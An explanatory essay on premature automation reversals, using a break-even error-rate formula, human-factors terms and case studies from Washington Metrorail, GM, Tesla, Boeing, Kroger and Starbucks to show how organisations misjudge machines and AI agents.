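# Premature automation reversals and what they show about how deployers misjudge AI

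## What counts as a premature automation reversal?

In 2015 Boeing began using robots to drill holes in the fuselage of its 777 airliner and install tens of thousands of fasteners that mechanics had previously put in by hand. In mid-2019, according to Boeing's *777 Quality Information*, the company began replacing the robots on the forward and aft sections with a simpler drilling machine, and mechanics went back to attaching the fasteners.

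A reversal happens when an organisation returns some or all of its automated work to people or to a simpler machine. The automation was premature if the organisation adopted it before the system could do the work at an acceptable total cost, though the system might later be able to. Reversals have happened in factories, shops, restaurants and public offices, and more recently at firms that gave work to generative AI, software that produces text, images or code. They are useful evidence about how organisations judge machines because they often reveal both what the organisation expected and what it got.

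### The main terms

The deployer is the organisation that puts a system to work and decides what it may do. Often somebody else built the system. The robots Boeing used on the 777, for example, came from Kuka Systems, a company with roots in car manufacturing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing ditched the robots on its 777 line* (2019). The people who know the machine best may therefore be at a different company from those who know the work best.

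Delegation means giving a system a task together with the authority to act on its own output. A program that recommends a refund to a clerk has only a task, while one that pays the refund also has authority. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) uses the word in nearly the same sense, but adds that whoever delegates also gives up much of the control over how the work is done, since an instruction like "fix a piece of code" leaves most of that open. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) uses a wider definition that also covers the assignment of responsibility and accountability. The narrow sense is more useful for discussing reversals because a deployer can take back a system's authority and still leave it the task.

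Capability is what a system can do at its best or in a test, while reliability is how often it does the task correctly under working conditions. In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) tie any claim of reliability to a stated period and operating conditions, and warn that the evidence may no longer hold when someone changes the model, the tools or the workflow. They consider an average score on a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) a measure of capability only.

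A system may succeed once, which is enough for a demonstration, but fail during a working week that requires five successes. Suppose it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each attempt, independent of the others. Over five attempts, it has a 99.999% chance of succeeding at least once but a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of succeeding every time.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) looked for this gap in AI agents, which are AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks with many steps. They ran each of 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on every task in two benchmarks, one for general assistant work and the other for simulated airline customer service. They also reworded the instructions and made some tools fail. Accuracy rose substantially over those 24 months, while reliability rose moderately in customer service and barely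 at all on the assistant tasks. The gap could be wider or narrower elsewhere, because two benchmarks cover little of what agents do and the team tried only one software set-up on each.

In a full reversal, the deployer gives all of the automated work back to people. In a partial reversal, it keeps the system for some of the work, as Boeing did with robots on the 777's middle section, or keeps it with less authority. Both are recalibrations, in which the deployer revises its estimate of the system and adjusts the system's authority to match.

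### When automating a task pays

A firm that automates has to judge what the system can do, what it will cost to run and supervise, and how much demand there will be for its output. The firm can get any one of these wrong and the others right. A kitchen robot might cook well but need a technician beside it all day, or it might cook well at low cost in a restaurant with too few customers. An outsider who knows only that the firm removed the robot can't tell which mistake it made.

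A company that reverses an automation may not have misjudged the AI, because its stated reason for automating can be a pretext. For example, a company that wanted to cut staff anyway might attribute the layoffs to AI. If it later rehires, that is weak evidence about how well it judges AI, since it may never have based the decision on what AI could do.

Simple arithmetic separates the genuine mistakes. For a single task,

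net gain = *s* − *c* − *pL*

where *s* is what the deployer saves by having the machine do the task instead of a person (after the machine's running costs), *c* is the cost of supervising it, *p* is the probability of an error and *L* is the cost of one error. The gain is zero when *pL* equals *s* − *c*. So the break-even error rate, above which automating the task costs more than it saves, is

break-even *p* = (*s* − *c*) / *L*

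If automating a task saves $4, supervision costs $0.50 and each error costs $50, the deployer breaks even at an error rate of 3.50/50, or 7%. A deployer that expects errors on 2% of tasks expects to gain $4 − $0.50 − $1, or $2.50 a task. If the actual rate is 8%, errors cost an average of $4 a task and the deployer loses $0.50 a task, even though a machine that gets 92% of its tasks right would probably look impressive in a demonstration.

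The break-even rate depends heavily on the other terms. If an error costs $500 instead of $50, the rate drops to 0.7%. If staff supervision costs $2, it drops to 4%, and if supervision costs the full $4, only a flawless machine breaks even. Supervision does sometimes cost that much. Mittal and colleagues paraphrase a Reddit user who "babysits" an AI agent and finds that the job takes several times longer than doing it alone. Tomašev and colleagues expect the same problem in critical work generally, because the monitoring needed to guard against very costly errors may make a person the cheaper choice.

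Supervision also changes which errors get through. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users of AI agents to rate different kinds of failure, and the kinds users rated most severe were also those they considered hardest to notice. These are users' impressions, and nobody measured how many failures they caught. But if the impressions are right, checking removes many of the minor errors and misses more of the severe ones, so a deployer that estimates *L* from the errors its staff catch will set it too low.

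A system's role matters for the same reason. Having a person review the output before it takes effect raises *c*, but most errors then take only time to correct. If the output is the final action, every error incurs the full *L*. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that an agent which succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable as an autonomous system.

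The formula assumes that the people who did the work before made no errors. If they made errors of the same kind on 1% of tasks, the machine's break-even rate in the example rises from 7% to 8%, and the disappointing machine is no worse than the staff it replaced once all costs are counted. The formula also leaves out volume, which depends on demand. If the machine costs $100,000 to install and gains $2.50 a task, it pays for itself after 40,000 tasks. A firm that finds buyers for only 30,000 loses $25,000, even if the machine works exactly as predicted.

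### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, had terms for the ways people go wrong with automation long before generative AI. The standard terms come from Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997), which distinguishes use, misuse, disuse and abuse.

Use is the operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. It is hard to predict because trust, workload and perceived risk all affect it, and people differ a great deal. Misuse is overreliance, in which the operator stops monitoring properly or lets the machine's output bias a decision. Disuse is neglecting automation that could have helped. Dzindolet, Dawe and colleagues (2001) noted in *A Framework of Automation Use*, a report for the US Army Research Laboratory, that research had found operators often relying too much on some aids and too little on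 others.

Parasuraman and Riley attribute disuse largely to false alarms, and they attribute the false alarms to designers who forget how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of faults but also goes off on 1% of flights without one. In 100,000 flights it will give 99 true alarms and 999 false ones. About ten in eleven alarms will be false, so a pilot who learns to ignore them is responding sensibly.

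Abuse occurs when designers or managers automate a function without due regard for the effect on human performance, so that the operator's job becomes a by-product of whatever the machine does. The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) had already pointed out that designers who try to eliminate the operator still leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate, which may be an arbitrary collection. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse.

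Of the four, abuse is the closest older term for premature automation, because it alone concerns the decision to automate and the people who make it. The match is loose because a firm can think hard about its workers and still overestimate demand, while one that ignores them may make money for years and never reverse the decision.

### Four questions for each case

To learn from a reversal, we need to know what the deployer predicted, what people then observed, what the deployer withdrew and what it kept. Without a prediction, there may have been no misjudgement. The observation should include a count of tasks as well as failures; Pan and colleagues decline to calculate failure rates from incident stories without such a count. Knowing what the deployer withdrew and what it kept helps us avoid mistaking a partial retreat for a total one. These four questions apply to every case, whether the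 machine is a robot or a chatbot.

A subway accident near Washington, D.C., shows how premature automation reversals work. The city's Metrorail system ran its trains automatically but had operators drive manually in bad weather. On November 17, 1995, after an increase in flat spots on train wheels, managers banned manual driving except in emergencies. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the accident and published its findings in *Collision of Washington Metropolitan Area Transit Authority Train T-111 with Standing Train* (1996).

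*Predicted.* After the accident, the general superintendent for rail transportation told investigators that automatic operation was "the safest operating mode we have", which is imperfect evidence of what he thought before. He had run something like a pilot, a limited trial before full deployment, but said it was undocumented. On a couple of occasions, staff had left one section of the line on automatic in bad weather to see what happened.

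Trains overran station platforms 14 times from November 1 to 17, and 49 times in the remaining 13 days of the month. Wetter weather does not seem to explain the increase, since 3.40 inches of rain and snow fell in the first period and only 1.37 in the second, although the periods are short and precipitation is a rough guide to how slippery rails are. Managers saw overruns as an inconvenience to passengers. On the snowy evening of January 6, 1996, a controller asked several times for permission to let operators drive manually, and his superior refused each time. Train T-111 then overran one station by a car's length. The overrun erased the train's assigned limit of 59 mph, and the control system defaulted to 75 mph. At the next station, Shady Grove, the train slid past the platform and hit a parked train, and the operator of T-111 died.

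*Withdrawn.* In February 1996 the transit authority capped train speeds at 49 mph in bad weather. Any train that received a command to go faster had to stop and continue manually to the next station.

*Kept.* Automatic operation remained the normal mode, so the reversal was partial.

Metrorail's record also includes the number of tasks, which most such stories lack. Its trains made 20,000 to 25,000 station stops a day and overran 400 to 450 times a year, or very roughly one stop in 20,000, so *p* was tiny. Managers misjudged *L*, which they took to be some annoyed passengers, and wrongly assumed that *p* would stay the same in snow. Snow was an exception, meaning a case outside the routine that a system was designed or tested for. According to the NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1996), a letter to the transit authority, the signalling was safe only if a train could slow by at least 1.65 mph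 every second, but the brake specification required only 0.88 mph per second on very slippery rails.

The ban closely fits the definition of abuse. It ended the operators' regular practice in manual driving, and the NTSB found that controllers were responsible for the trains day to day but lacked the authority to carry out that responsibility. Misuse followed, and the superintendent in charge of the control room that night told investigators he had had "100 percent confidence in the system".

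### Premature or never workable

The all-weather rule at Metrorail was probably premature, because it might have been sound once the brakes and signalling were made compatible. The NTSB recommended making them compatible, so it must have thought engineers could do it.

Other projects would never have worked. In terms of the formula, automation is premature when better machines, or a redesign of the work around them, could plausibly bring *p* below the break-even rate or reduce *c*. It is unworkable when the obstacle is outside the machine. If a person must check every answer, and checking takes them as long as producing the answer, supervision uses up the saving however good the system becomes. Greater accuracy also doesn't help if nobody wants the product.

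When a firm reverses an automation, nobody can be sure whether it automated the task too early or the task was never workable. The best evidence comes later, if someone automates the same task at an acceptable cost. Until then, "never workable" is an uncertain forecast, though the cause of the failure gives some indication. In tests by Rabanser and colleagues, newer AI models broke rules much less often than older ones and were better at estimating their own chance of success, but they were only slightly better at giving the same result when they repeated a task. On that evidence, a firm that withdrew an agent in 2025 for breaking its rules has more reason to try again soon than one that withdrew it for handling identical requests differently.

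## What happened when manufacturers automated too far?

Manufacturers count the cars or aircraft they finish, so they can soon see from their output when automation falls short. General Motors (GM) in the 1980s, Tesla in 2017–18 and Boeing in 2015–19 gave robots assembly work that people had been doing, and all three got less from the robots than they expected.

### General Motors

When Roger Smith became GM's chief executive in 1981, Japanese carmakers were winning American customers with small, reliable and competitively priced cars. Smith thought GM's problem was the cost of labour. *GM and the Great Automation Solution*, from Dartmouth's Tuck School, reports that he believed robots could "do anything". The theory was that new automated factories would build better cars than the competition, in greater volume and more cheaply. In 1982 GM announced a "factory of the future" in Saginaw,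 Michigan. *A Smarter Strategy for Using Robots*, by Armstrong and Shah, describes a plan for 4,000 robots there, which GM hoped would shorten its five-year production cycle by up to two years.

The published totals for Smith's programme count different things. Tuck puts its cost at $40–45 billion, most of it for factory automation. *Management Practices, Relational Contracts, and the Decline of General Motors* (Helper and Henderson, 2014) cites over $45 billion for 1980 to 1985, but that includes the companies GM bought. GM's finance chief, F. Alan Smith, said in 1986 that GM had spent $45 billion since 1980 on its whole automotive business and planned capital spending of another $34.7 billion from 1986 through 1989. His two figures add up to about $80 billion, but the robots alone must have cost much less, because that total includes planned spending and much that a carmaker would have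 spent anyway.

GM's Hamtramck plant in Detroit opened in 1985. It cost $500 million and had 260 robots and 50 automated guided vehicles (driverless carts that carry parts), according to *GM's Plants*, a University of Texas web page. *Results*, from the same University of Texas project, reports that robots dismembered each other, smashed cars, fitted the wrong equipment and sprayed paint everywhere. The guided vehicles often broke down, and the monitoring computers produced more data than workers had time to read, so adjustments came too late. A year after opening, the plant was running at half its capacity. The Texas pages retell press reports from 1991 and may exaggerate some details, but Tuck also reports that glitches in computer-integrated systems held some GM plants to 50% of capacity.

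The company as a whole did not catch up either. In 1986 GM made 11.7 cars per employee, Ford 16.1 and Toyota 57.7. Those numbers exaggerate the gap if Toyota bought more of its parts from outside, since it would then need fewer employees per car. Helper and Henderson cite a fairer comparison by MIT's International Motor Vehicle Program, which found that even after adjusting for differences between the plants, GM's factory in Framingham, Massachusetts, needed nearly twice as many hours to assemble a car as Toyota's in Takaoka. GM's trend over time is better evidence about the robots than its gap with Toyota. GM's internal reports showed in 1985 that four years of heavy spending had left the Japanese cost advantage unchanged, and two UCLA researchers, Lieberman and Dhawan, found that GM's plant productivity fell from 1984 to 1991.

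One reason is that Smith was trying to cut a small part of GM's costs. Direct labour, including what GM owed to retired workers, made up only 10% of the total, according to Helper and Henderson, while purchased parts made up 70%. If robots had replaced half of that labour for free, GM's costs would have fallen by 5%. But Robert Lutz, who had been an executive at GM, Ford and Chrysler, said the planners forgot that they were replacing hourly workers with technicians, who cost much more, and taking on huge capital costs that a plant could recover only by running at full capacity.

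### The plant with ordinary equipment

GM already had a factory that did better without many robots. In 1984 it and Toyota reopened GM's closed plant in Fremont, California, as a joint venture called New United Motor Manufacturing, Inc. (NUMMI). Under GM, the plant had been one of the company's least productive, with unexcused absenteeism often above 20% and a backlog of more than 1,000 grievances. Toyota agreed to rehire the entire union leadership, and 99% of the initial assembly workers had worked there under GM. Toyota grouped the workers into teams and gave them more power to stop the line when they saw a problem. *Failure Reasons*, also from the University of Texas, reports that NUMMI was about as productive as GM's high-tech factories. Helper and Henderson report that it became comparable to Toyota's plants in Japan in both quality and productivity.

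The site and most of the workforce hadn't changed, so they can't explain the improvement. Management is the obvious explanation, though the product also helped, because NUMMI was building Toyota's Corolla.

GM found NUMMI hard to copy. A vice president had one manager photograph every square inch of it so that another plant could match it. Some GM factories installed the cord that workers pull to call for help or stop the line, but workers there got yelled at for pulling it. The cord is a way to handle exceptions, but stopping the line for a popular model can cost $10,000 a minute in lost profit. The cord is worthwhile only if workers can judge which faults justify a stop and trust their managers not to punish them for stopping.

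Like NUMMI, a comparison of Japanese carmakers suggests that GM's trouble was not too few robots. Toyota was less automated than Nissan but more successful, according to Dartmouth's Tuck School, though the two firms may have differed in many other ways. Other carmakers also found Toyota's methods hard to adopt. John Paul MacDuffie and colleagues surveyed car plants around the world and found only slow progress toward a Toyota-style production system from 1986 to 1993, according to Helper and Henderson.

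Helper and Henderson put much of the blame for GM's decline on its relations with workers and suppliers. They think the popular explanation, high wages and pensions, is seriously incomplete. They argue that GM denied the Japanese threat for over a decade, then took years to understand what Toyota was doing, and then struggled to build what economists call relational contracts, which are understandings that nobody can fully write down or prove in court and that hold because both sides expect to keep dealing with each other. At a GM parts plant in Trenton, New Jersey, which Helper visited in 1990, managers had invited suggestions and trained workers to chart quality. The workers produced large numbers of suggestions and charts, but nobody was assigned to read them, and the workers soon gave up. This account persuasively explains why GM recovered so slowly. It explains less about why Smith bought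 so many robots, and Helper and Henderson treat his spending on technology mainly as a sign that GM was neither short of money nor fixated on quick returns.

GM's reversal, if it was one, is hard to date because histories of the programme give much more detail about the spending than about which robots GM later removed. GM did abandon the idea that machines could substitute for Toyota's methods, but it did not have those methods broadly in place until well into the 2000s, and it went bankrupt in 2009. The case is therefore strong evidence that a firm expected too much from automation, but much weaker evidence that it handed work back to people.

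### Tesla's Model 3

Tesla's reversal is much better documented, because the company published weekly production figures and its chief executive, Elon Musk, discussed the mistakes in public. Musk wanted to treat the factory as a product, "the machine that builds the machine", and expected heavy automation to make production much faster and cheaper. Tesla aimed to build 5,000 Model 3 sedans a week.

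Tesla built 260 Model 3s in the third quarter of 2017. Its target for the end of March 2018 was 2,500 a week, but it made 2,020, as Korosec (2018) reported in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'*. Its best week in April reached 2,270. That month Musk wrote that "excessive automation at Tesla was a mistake" and that the mistake was his. He also said Tesla had scrapped the "crazy complex network of conveyor belts" it had built for the assembly line.

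The best-described failure is a Tesla robot that Musk called the fluffer bot. It used a vision system to pick up fibreglass mats and glue them to the top of the battery pack, but it often failed to pick up the mat or put it in the wrong place, and the line kept breaking down. On Tesla's *TSLA Q1 2018 Earnings Call* (2018), Musk said that human hands were far better at the job and that the engineers who maintained such a machine cost far more than the labour it saved. Tesla then tested a car without the mats and found that the cabin was no noisier, so even a reliable robot would have been doing an unnecessary task.

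Outside analysts had already argued that the approach could not pay for itself. Max Warburton and A.M. Sacconaghi of the research firm Bernstein estimated that Tesla had spent about twice as much as a traditional carmaker for each unit of capacity, and said it had gone wrong in final assembly, where parts go into the painted body. Business Insider's *The robots are killing Tesla* reproduces their calculation, which assumes that final assembly takes ten hours of labour at $30 an hour and that robots remove five of those hours. That saves $150 a car, but an engineer to look after the robots costs $100, leaving $50. The automation also adds about $4,000 of capital for each car of annual capacity, or some $570 a car over seven years of production. Tesla would therefore lose about $520 a car even if the robots never made an error.

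That estimate also depends on the factory running at full capacity. At 2,270 cars a week instead of 5,000, the extra capital cost would be about $1,260 per car.

Warburton had spent part of his career at the MIT programme that compared Framingham with Takaoka, so he knew car plants well, but neither he nor Sacconaghi had seen Tesla's. Tesla's finance chief, Deepak Ahuja, disputed the general picture on the earnings call, saying that at 5,000 cars a week, depreciation would be well below $2,000 a car and well below most competitors'. He gave no breakdown for final assembly, so the Bernstein estimate remains rough but plausible.

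The analysts' technical objection, as Quartz reported it, was that robots can't deal with the inconsistencies and small problems that people can handle during assembly, and that these may turn into quality problems later. Warburton concluded that "automation in final assembly doesn't work", citing failed attempts by Fiat and Volkswagen.

Tesla reversed less of its automation than that verdict suggests. In its May 2018 shareholder letter, Tesla (2018) admitted to "adding too much automation too quickly" and said it had introduced manual or semi-automated work in portions of the battery module line, part of the system that moved materials, and two steps of general assembly. It called these changes temporary. Body welding and most of the rest stayed automated, as did some awkward assembly jobs, including installing the seats, wheels and instrument panel.

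Tesla then compared two assembly lines in something close to an experiment. The main line, GA3, relied on hundreds of robotic lifters to bring components to the cars. The lifters often weren't working, and they were packed so densely that problems were hard to fix. Tesla therefore built a second line, GA4, with a layout like the one it already used for its older models. In August, Tesla (2018) reported that the two lines were roughly equal in quality and production cost. By then, GA4 had helped it reach 5,000 cars a week.

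If the costs really were equal, GA3's extra machinery had gained Tesla almost nothing. The comparison rests only on Tesla's own assessment, though, and GA3 was still short of full speed, which would have made its cars look more expensive than they would be later. According to the same letter, general assembly accounted for about 3% of the cost of a Model 3, excluding components, so even complete success would have saved little, as at GM. But GA3 was about to reach 5,000 cars a week on its own, so Warburton's claim that such automation doesn't work was too strong, even though it worked late and brought little benefit.

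In June 2018, Musk told shareholders that one of Tesla's biggest mistakes was automating jobs that were "super easy" for people and "really hard" for robots, according to Fortune (2018). At the same meeting, he said he was trying to "recalibrate" his production forecasts.

He kept pursuing automated assembly. For the Cybercab, a driverless two-seat taxi, Tesla redesigned the car and the process together. Workers and machines build its sections on separate lines and join them at the end (DonanımHaber, *Tesla'dan üretim devrimi*). Jin (2026) reports in *Tesla собирает Cybercab по-новому* that this is five times faster than building ordinary cars. DoNews' *特斯拉Cybercab深度解析* gives figures of 78% automation and only 25 stations in final assembly, but it is a machine-written summary of a factory visit in November 2026, which makes it a shaky source for precise numbers. According to Potter's *Tesla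 Bets $3.3 Billion On Cybercab Production At Giga Berlin*, Tesla is confident enough to plan a €3 billion expansion in Germany that could eventually build a million Cybercabs a year, with output from 2029.

If the Cybercab line proves cheap to run, that will suggest that Tesla automated the Model 3 too early, before it had a car designed for robots to build. A fast line wouldn't be enough to show this, because Bernstein's objection was about cost.

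### Boeing's fuselage robots

Boeing had better reasons to automate than GM or Tesla did. Its mechanics drilled and fastened 777 fuselage panels with power tools, repetitive work that strained their shoulders and hands, according to AIN's *Boeing Confronts Challenges of 777 Automation Push* (2016). When Boeing (2014) announced the robots, it said more than half of all injuries on the 777 programme had happened in this phase of production. It said robots would install the roughly 60,000 fasteners that people were installing by hand, and predicted fewer injuries, shorter build times and better quality.

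The plan for the factory floor was more modest, with robots doing the hardest 20% of the fastening in each section and mechanics doing the rest, according to Gates in *Boeing's struggle with 777 assembly robots adds to Everett production snarl*. Mechanics first lined up 14 large panels on a cradle, using holes drilled by suppliers, and tacked them together. The cradle then rolled to a cell where four robots worked in pairs. In each pair, the robot outside the fuselage drilled a hole and inserted a rivet while its partner inside flattened the other end. The joint was bad if the two robots were mistimed or out of position.

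Boeing had trouble keeping the robots synchronized. On one sharply curved part of a fuselage, they put in several hundred rivets before engineers saw that the work was too imprecise, and workers had to take the rivets out. On another aircraft, someone changed the software and ran it without a simulation first, and the robots scored a skin panel so badly that Boeing replaced it. Boeing's policy was to keep the assembly line moving regardless, so unfinished jobs travelled down it with the aircraft. Mechanics further along worked weekends, with two days off a month, and finished some of the jobs on the airfield.

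Some mechanics told Gates that the robots were to blame. Jason Clark, the Boeing vice president in charge of 777 operations, said the robots contributed but were not the major cause. He pointed to parts shortages, including those from a strike at a Spokane supplier, and to how few sections the robots had built, about 20 in all and one for every second aircraft. His explanation is reasonable for 2016 but accounts for less of what came later.

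Early the next year, Boeing told the local paper, HeraldNet, that the trouble was over. In *Boeing's automated 777 production system is back on track*, Clark said the old process had depended on mechanics who adjusted as they worked. They did not drill every rivet in exactly the same spot or load every panel in exactly the same position, and they didn't need to. Boeing had never had to measure how much they adjusted. The robots needed the rivets and panels in exactly the same positions each time, and at first just placing the panels accurately enough put production up to two days behind schedule.

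Boeing cited as evidence of recovery that accidents in the robots' building led to about a tenth as many repairs as those on the traditional line. But the robots were still building only every other forward section, so the difference may partly reflect their lighter workload. In October 2017 Boeing stopped loading new sections onto the 777 line. Workers told AIN for *Boeing's 777 Line Stumbles as Traveled Work Mounts* (2017) that they were about 3,000 jobs behind, more than three times the usual number. They said managers had announced a four-day halt, longer than any they could remember. A spokesperson said the extra time had always been part of the production plan.

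In 2019, a simpler machine, a computer-controlled drill, replaced the robots on the forward and aft sections. It rides along flexible tracks that mechanics fix to the fuselage, while other mechanics work on the fasteners from inside.

Boeing calls this a change in the "type of automation". Maan, Johnson and Hepher (2019) wrote in a Reuters report, *Boeing drops automation system used to build 777 jets*, that Boeing would "partially switch back to mechanics". Both descriptions are partly right. Drilling remained automated, with a simpler machine, but people took back the fastening that robots had been doing, a job the 2014 announcement had promised to robots. The headlines about ditching robots made the retreat sound bigger than it was, because the vast majority of the work in the new building was already manual in early 2017, by Clark's account. Boeing did not plan to change its total staffing.

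Boeing also says that the new method needs less handwork than the robots did. This is plausible even though people now attach the fasteners, because people also had to remove and redo the robots' mistakes by hand. Boeing has not published the hours, so outsiders can't check. If the claim is true, the robots failed to reduce labour, which is what automation is supposed to do most reliably.

Boeing kept the automation on the middle section, where it had chosen fasteners that need only one robot, working outside, while mechanics follow along inside and put on the collars. The flex tracks divide the work in much the same way. Boeing dropped the arrangement in which two machines had to synchronise their work from opposite sides of a sheet of metal. That suggests synchronisation was the main obstacle, although Boeing has never said so and the middle section may have been easier for other reasons.

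It is also unclear whether the robots were premature or unworkable. Leeham News (2019) quoted Jessica Kinman of Dassault Systèmes, who said that Airbus and others used the same kind of system successfully. Dassault advises manufacturers on digital factories, so she had an interest in saying this. But if she was right, the idea was sound and the problem lay with Boeing or the 777. The aircraft's age may have contributed, since the 777 went into production in the early 1990s and Boeing had to replace some rivets with fasteners that were easier for the machines to handle. Clark told the Los Angeles Times that the episode had "taught us how to design for automation".

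### Speed and changing everything at once

Haste is the usual explanation for failures like these, and it fits two of the three. The University of Texas project attributes GM's failure to doing too much in too little time, and contrasts it with Ford and Chrysler, which were close to bankruptcy in the early 1980s and had to automate more cautiously. Musk said that Tesla had put too much new technology into the Model 3 at once instead of in stages. When the car, the line and the robots are all new, engineers find it hard to tell which one is causing a fault. A line with many linked machines also stops whenever one of them does.

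Boeing automated cautiously, but its robots still didn't work. It began developing its system in 2012, tested it at a separate site, and introduced it on an aircraft it had been building for two decades so that it could solve the problems before the new 777X. It added one type of rivet at a time and ran the robots, in Clark's words, "very, very slow". This slow pace even created some of the backlog, because Boeing's other lines kept to their schedule. But Boeing did change its method of holding the fuselage together during assembly all at once, removing the rigid tooling at the same time as the mechanics' tools. It later dropped the robots but kept the new method of aligning the panels, so the two changes could be separated.

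How quickly a manufacturer automates probably affects the cost of a failure more than its likelihood. Boeing's trouble was confined to a few sections of one aircraft, and the company could keep building the others the old way, whereas GM had committed whole factories to automation.

The three companies also took different amounts of time to respond. Tesla tore out conveyors about six months after its first reported shortfall, while Boeing took about four years to respond. GM's spending on new technology and automation rose from $6 billion in 1983 to $9 billion in 1984 and $10 billion in 1985. It planned to spend still more, even though its own reports in 1985 showed no gain on the Japanese. Tesla probably moved faster partly because it was under financial pressure. It was in debt, Moody's had just downgraded its credit rating, and every week of slow production hurt. GM had enough money to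 absorb years of mistakes, and its board kept approving the plans. Tesla's results were probably also easier to judge, because anyone could compare the number of cars it made per week with a public target. At GM the robots' effect was spread across dozens of plants, and managers who wanted to believe in them could blame the strikes, the start-up or the workers.

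## What happened when shops and restaurants automated too far?

Automation in a shop or restaurant also depends on the customers, who decide how much work the machines get and often do part of the job themselves. Kroger, the largest grocer in the United States, bought robots that picked groceries cheaply, but it did not get enough orders to pay for them.

### Kroger's robotic warehouses

In 2018 Kroger partnered exclusively with Ocado, a British online grocer that also sells its warehouse technology to other retailers. They planned 20 robotic warehouses to fill online orders. Wilson (2023) writes in *Kroger reportedly slows Ocado fulfillment center rollout* that Kroger expected as many as 20 to be running within three years, but according to the trade publication Supply Chain Dive, Kroger projected only that it would identify the sites by then. Kroger opened the first warehouse in Monroe,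 Ohio, in March 2021 and the eighth in Frederick, Maryland, in June 2023.

At the main sites, more than 1,000 robots move around a giant grid that holds containers of groceries and finished orders. Software plans the delivery routes, and vans take the orders to customers up to 90 minutes away.

The robots picked orders efficiently. Ocado's chief executive, Tim Steiner, told investors in early 2025 that one of its warehouses needed about 10 minutes of human labour for an order of 45 to 50 items, roughly an hour less than a store would, Supply Chain Dive reported. Steiner was selling the system, but Kroger's managers also thought it had made picking cheaper. In June 2023 Kroger's finance chief said the cost per order at Monroe had improved substantially, according to Grocery Dive. Rodney McMullen, who ran Kroger until March 2025, said the warehouses had cut the cost of picking and packing but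 that Kroger could not deliver enough orders to offset the longer trips, according to a CoStar report cited in Bisnow's *Kroger To Pay $350M To Close Robotic Warehouses*.

Invented but plausible costs show how that can happen. If store workers cost $20 an hour, the robots save about $20 an order. If a van and its driver cost $45 an hour, each delivery costs $15 when they make three an hour and $45 when they make one. The extra $30 is more than the robots save, even before Kroger pays for the warehouse, which costs nearly the same however few orders it handles.

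Ken Fenyo, a former Kroger executive, told Grocery Dive that putting the warehouses outside cities was a key flaw, because too few people ordered and the vans had to drive too far. The site in Groveland, Florida, also had few existing customers to move online, because Kroger had almost no stores in the state.

Americans still wanted to buy groceries online. Kroger's online sales rose 17% in the last full quarter before it announced the closures, and orders that arrived within two hours grew by more than 30%, according to Kroger's *Q3 2025 Earnings Call* (2025). Kroger had bet that customers would accept slower delivery in return for reasonable prices. Many preferred speed, and a store ten minutes away can deliver much sooner than a warehouse 90 minutes away.

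Kroger took a long time to act on its doubts. It stopped starting new sites in September 2023, three months after the Frederick warehouse opened, and in March 2024 it closed three smaller depots that passed on orders from the main warehouses. In early 2025 it was still planning to open warehouses in Charlotte and Phoenix. In November 2025 it announced it would close its warehouses in Frederick, Groveland and Pleasant Prairie, Wisconsin, in January 2026, and it cancelled the one planned for Charlotte. Store workers would pick more of the orders, and couriers from Instacart, DoorDash and Uber Eats would deliver them.

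Kroger recorded a charge of $2.6 billion, mostly for a reduction in the value of its assets. It also agreed to pay Ocado $350 million, mainly to replace fees that Ocado would have earned from the three closed sites and Charlotte, according to Ocado Group's *Update on Kroger Partnership* (2025). Chain Store Age's *Kroger to pay $350 million to automation partner* notes that it is unclear whether the charge includes the payment, so adding the two figures may count some money twice.

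In return, Kroger expected its online business to make $400 million more in 2026. Its finance chief, David Kennerley, said that part of this was lower depreciation, so the cash gain would be smaller. He said Kroger had already halved its online losses in the quarter before the announcement. By December 2026 online sales were growing at 16% and had become more profitable, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Kroger Q3 2026* (2026), but the closures explain only part of the improvement.

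Kroger kept the warehouses in Monroe, Dallas, Atlanta, Denver and Detroit. Ron Sargent, its interim chief executive, had said in September 2025 that automated sites did better in some densely populated areas with strong demand, Newsday reported. Ocado Group predicted in its *Half Year Results 2025* (2025) that the Detroit warehouse would handle 50% more than its original design capacity, and Kroger ordered more capacity there. The Phoenix project also continued, though Quilter's *Ocado results highlight just how challenging a year it has been* (2026) reports a two-year delay.

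Ocado's own grocery business in Britain is further evidence that the technology can be profitable. It made an adjusted pre-tax profit of £12 million in the first half of 2026, after a £17 million loss a year earlier, according to Ocado Group's *Half Year Results 2026* (2026). That is thin for a business with years of practice. Sobeys, a Canadian grocer, has also closed Ocado warehouses, and Kroger attributed its $2.6 billion charge partly to the performance of the whole network. Density probably made the five remaining sites better than the other three without making all of them good investments.

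The closed sites look more unworkable than premature, because their customers were too spread out and faster robots would not have solved that. The sites might have done better if online shopping had kept growing as it did during the COVID-19 pandemic.

### Starbucks goes back twice

In 2022 Starbucks began installing the Siren system, equipment meant to make drinks and food easier to prepare. According to PEX Network's *Starbucks*, Brian Niccol told analysts in April 2025 that the company had been cutting labour in its cafés "with the hope that equipment could offset the removal", and that this assumption had turned out to be wrong. Niccol, who had become chief executive in September 2024, halted the wider rollout of Siren and announced that Starbucks would add baristas at thousands of cafés.

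His remark is weaker evidence against the machines than it sounds. Siren was in fewer than 10% of the company's own US cafés, according to CBS News' *Starbucks' latest strategic pivot involves less automation, more baristas*. Unless Niccol meant other equipment, most of the cafés that lost staff can't have received the machines meant to make up for the loss. Starbucks may have had a good machine but cut staff before installing it. Niccol also had an incentive to be harsh about a plan he had inherited, since US same-store sales had fallen 2% the year before and he was asking investors to pay for more labour.

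Starbucks only partly reversed its automation. Niccol said the company might still use Siren in some cafés, and it continued testing an algorithm that decides the order in which baristas make drinks. He said the algorithm had brought waits below four minutes.

In September 2025, Starbucks announced an AI tool from NomadGo that counted milk, syrups and other drink ingredients. In February 2026, Reuters quoted people at Starbucks who said the app often miscounted or mislabelled items and missed bottles on the shelf. Starbucks withdrew the tool that May.

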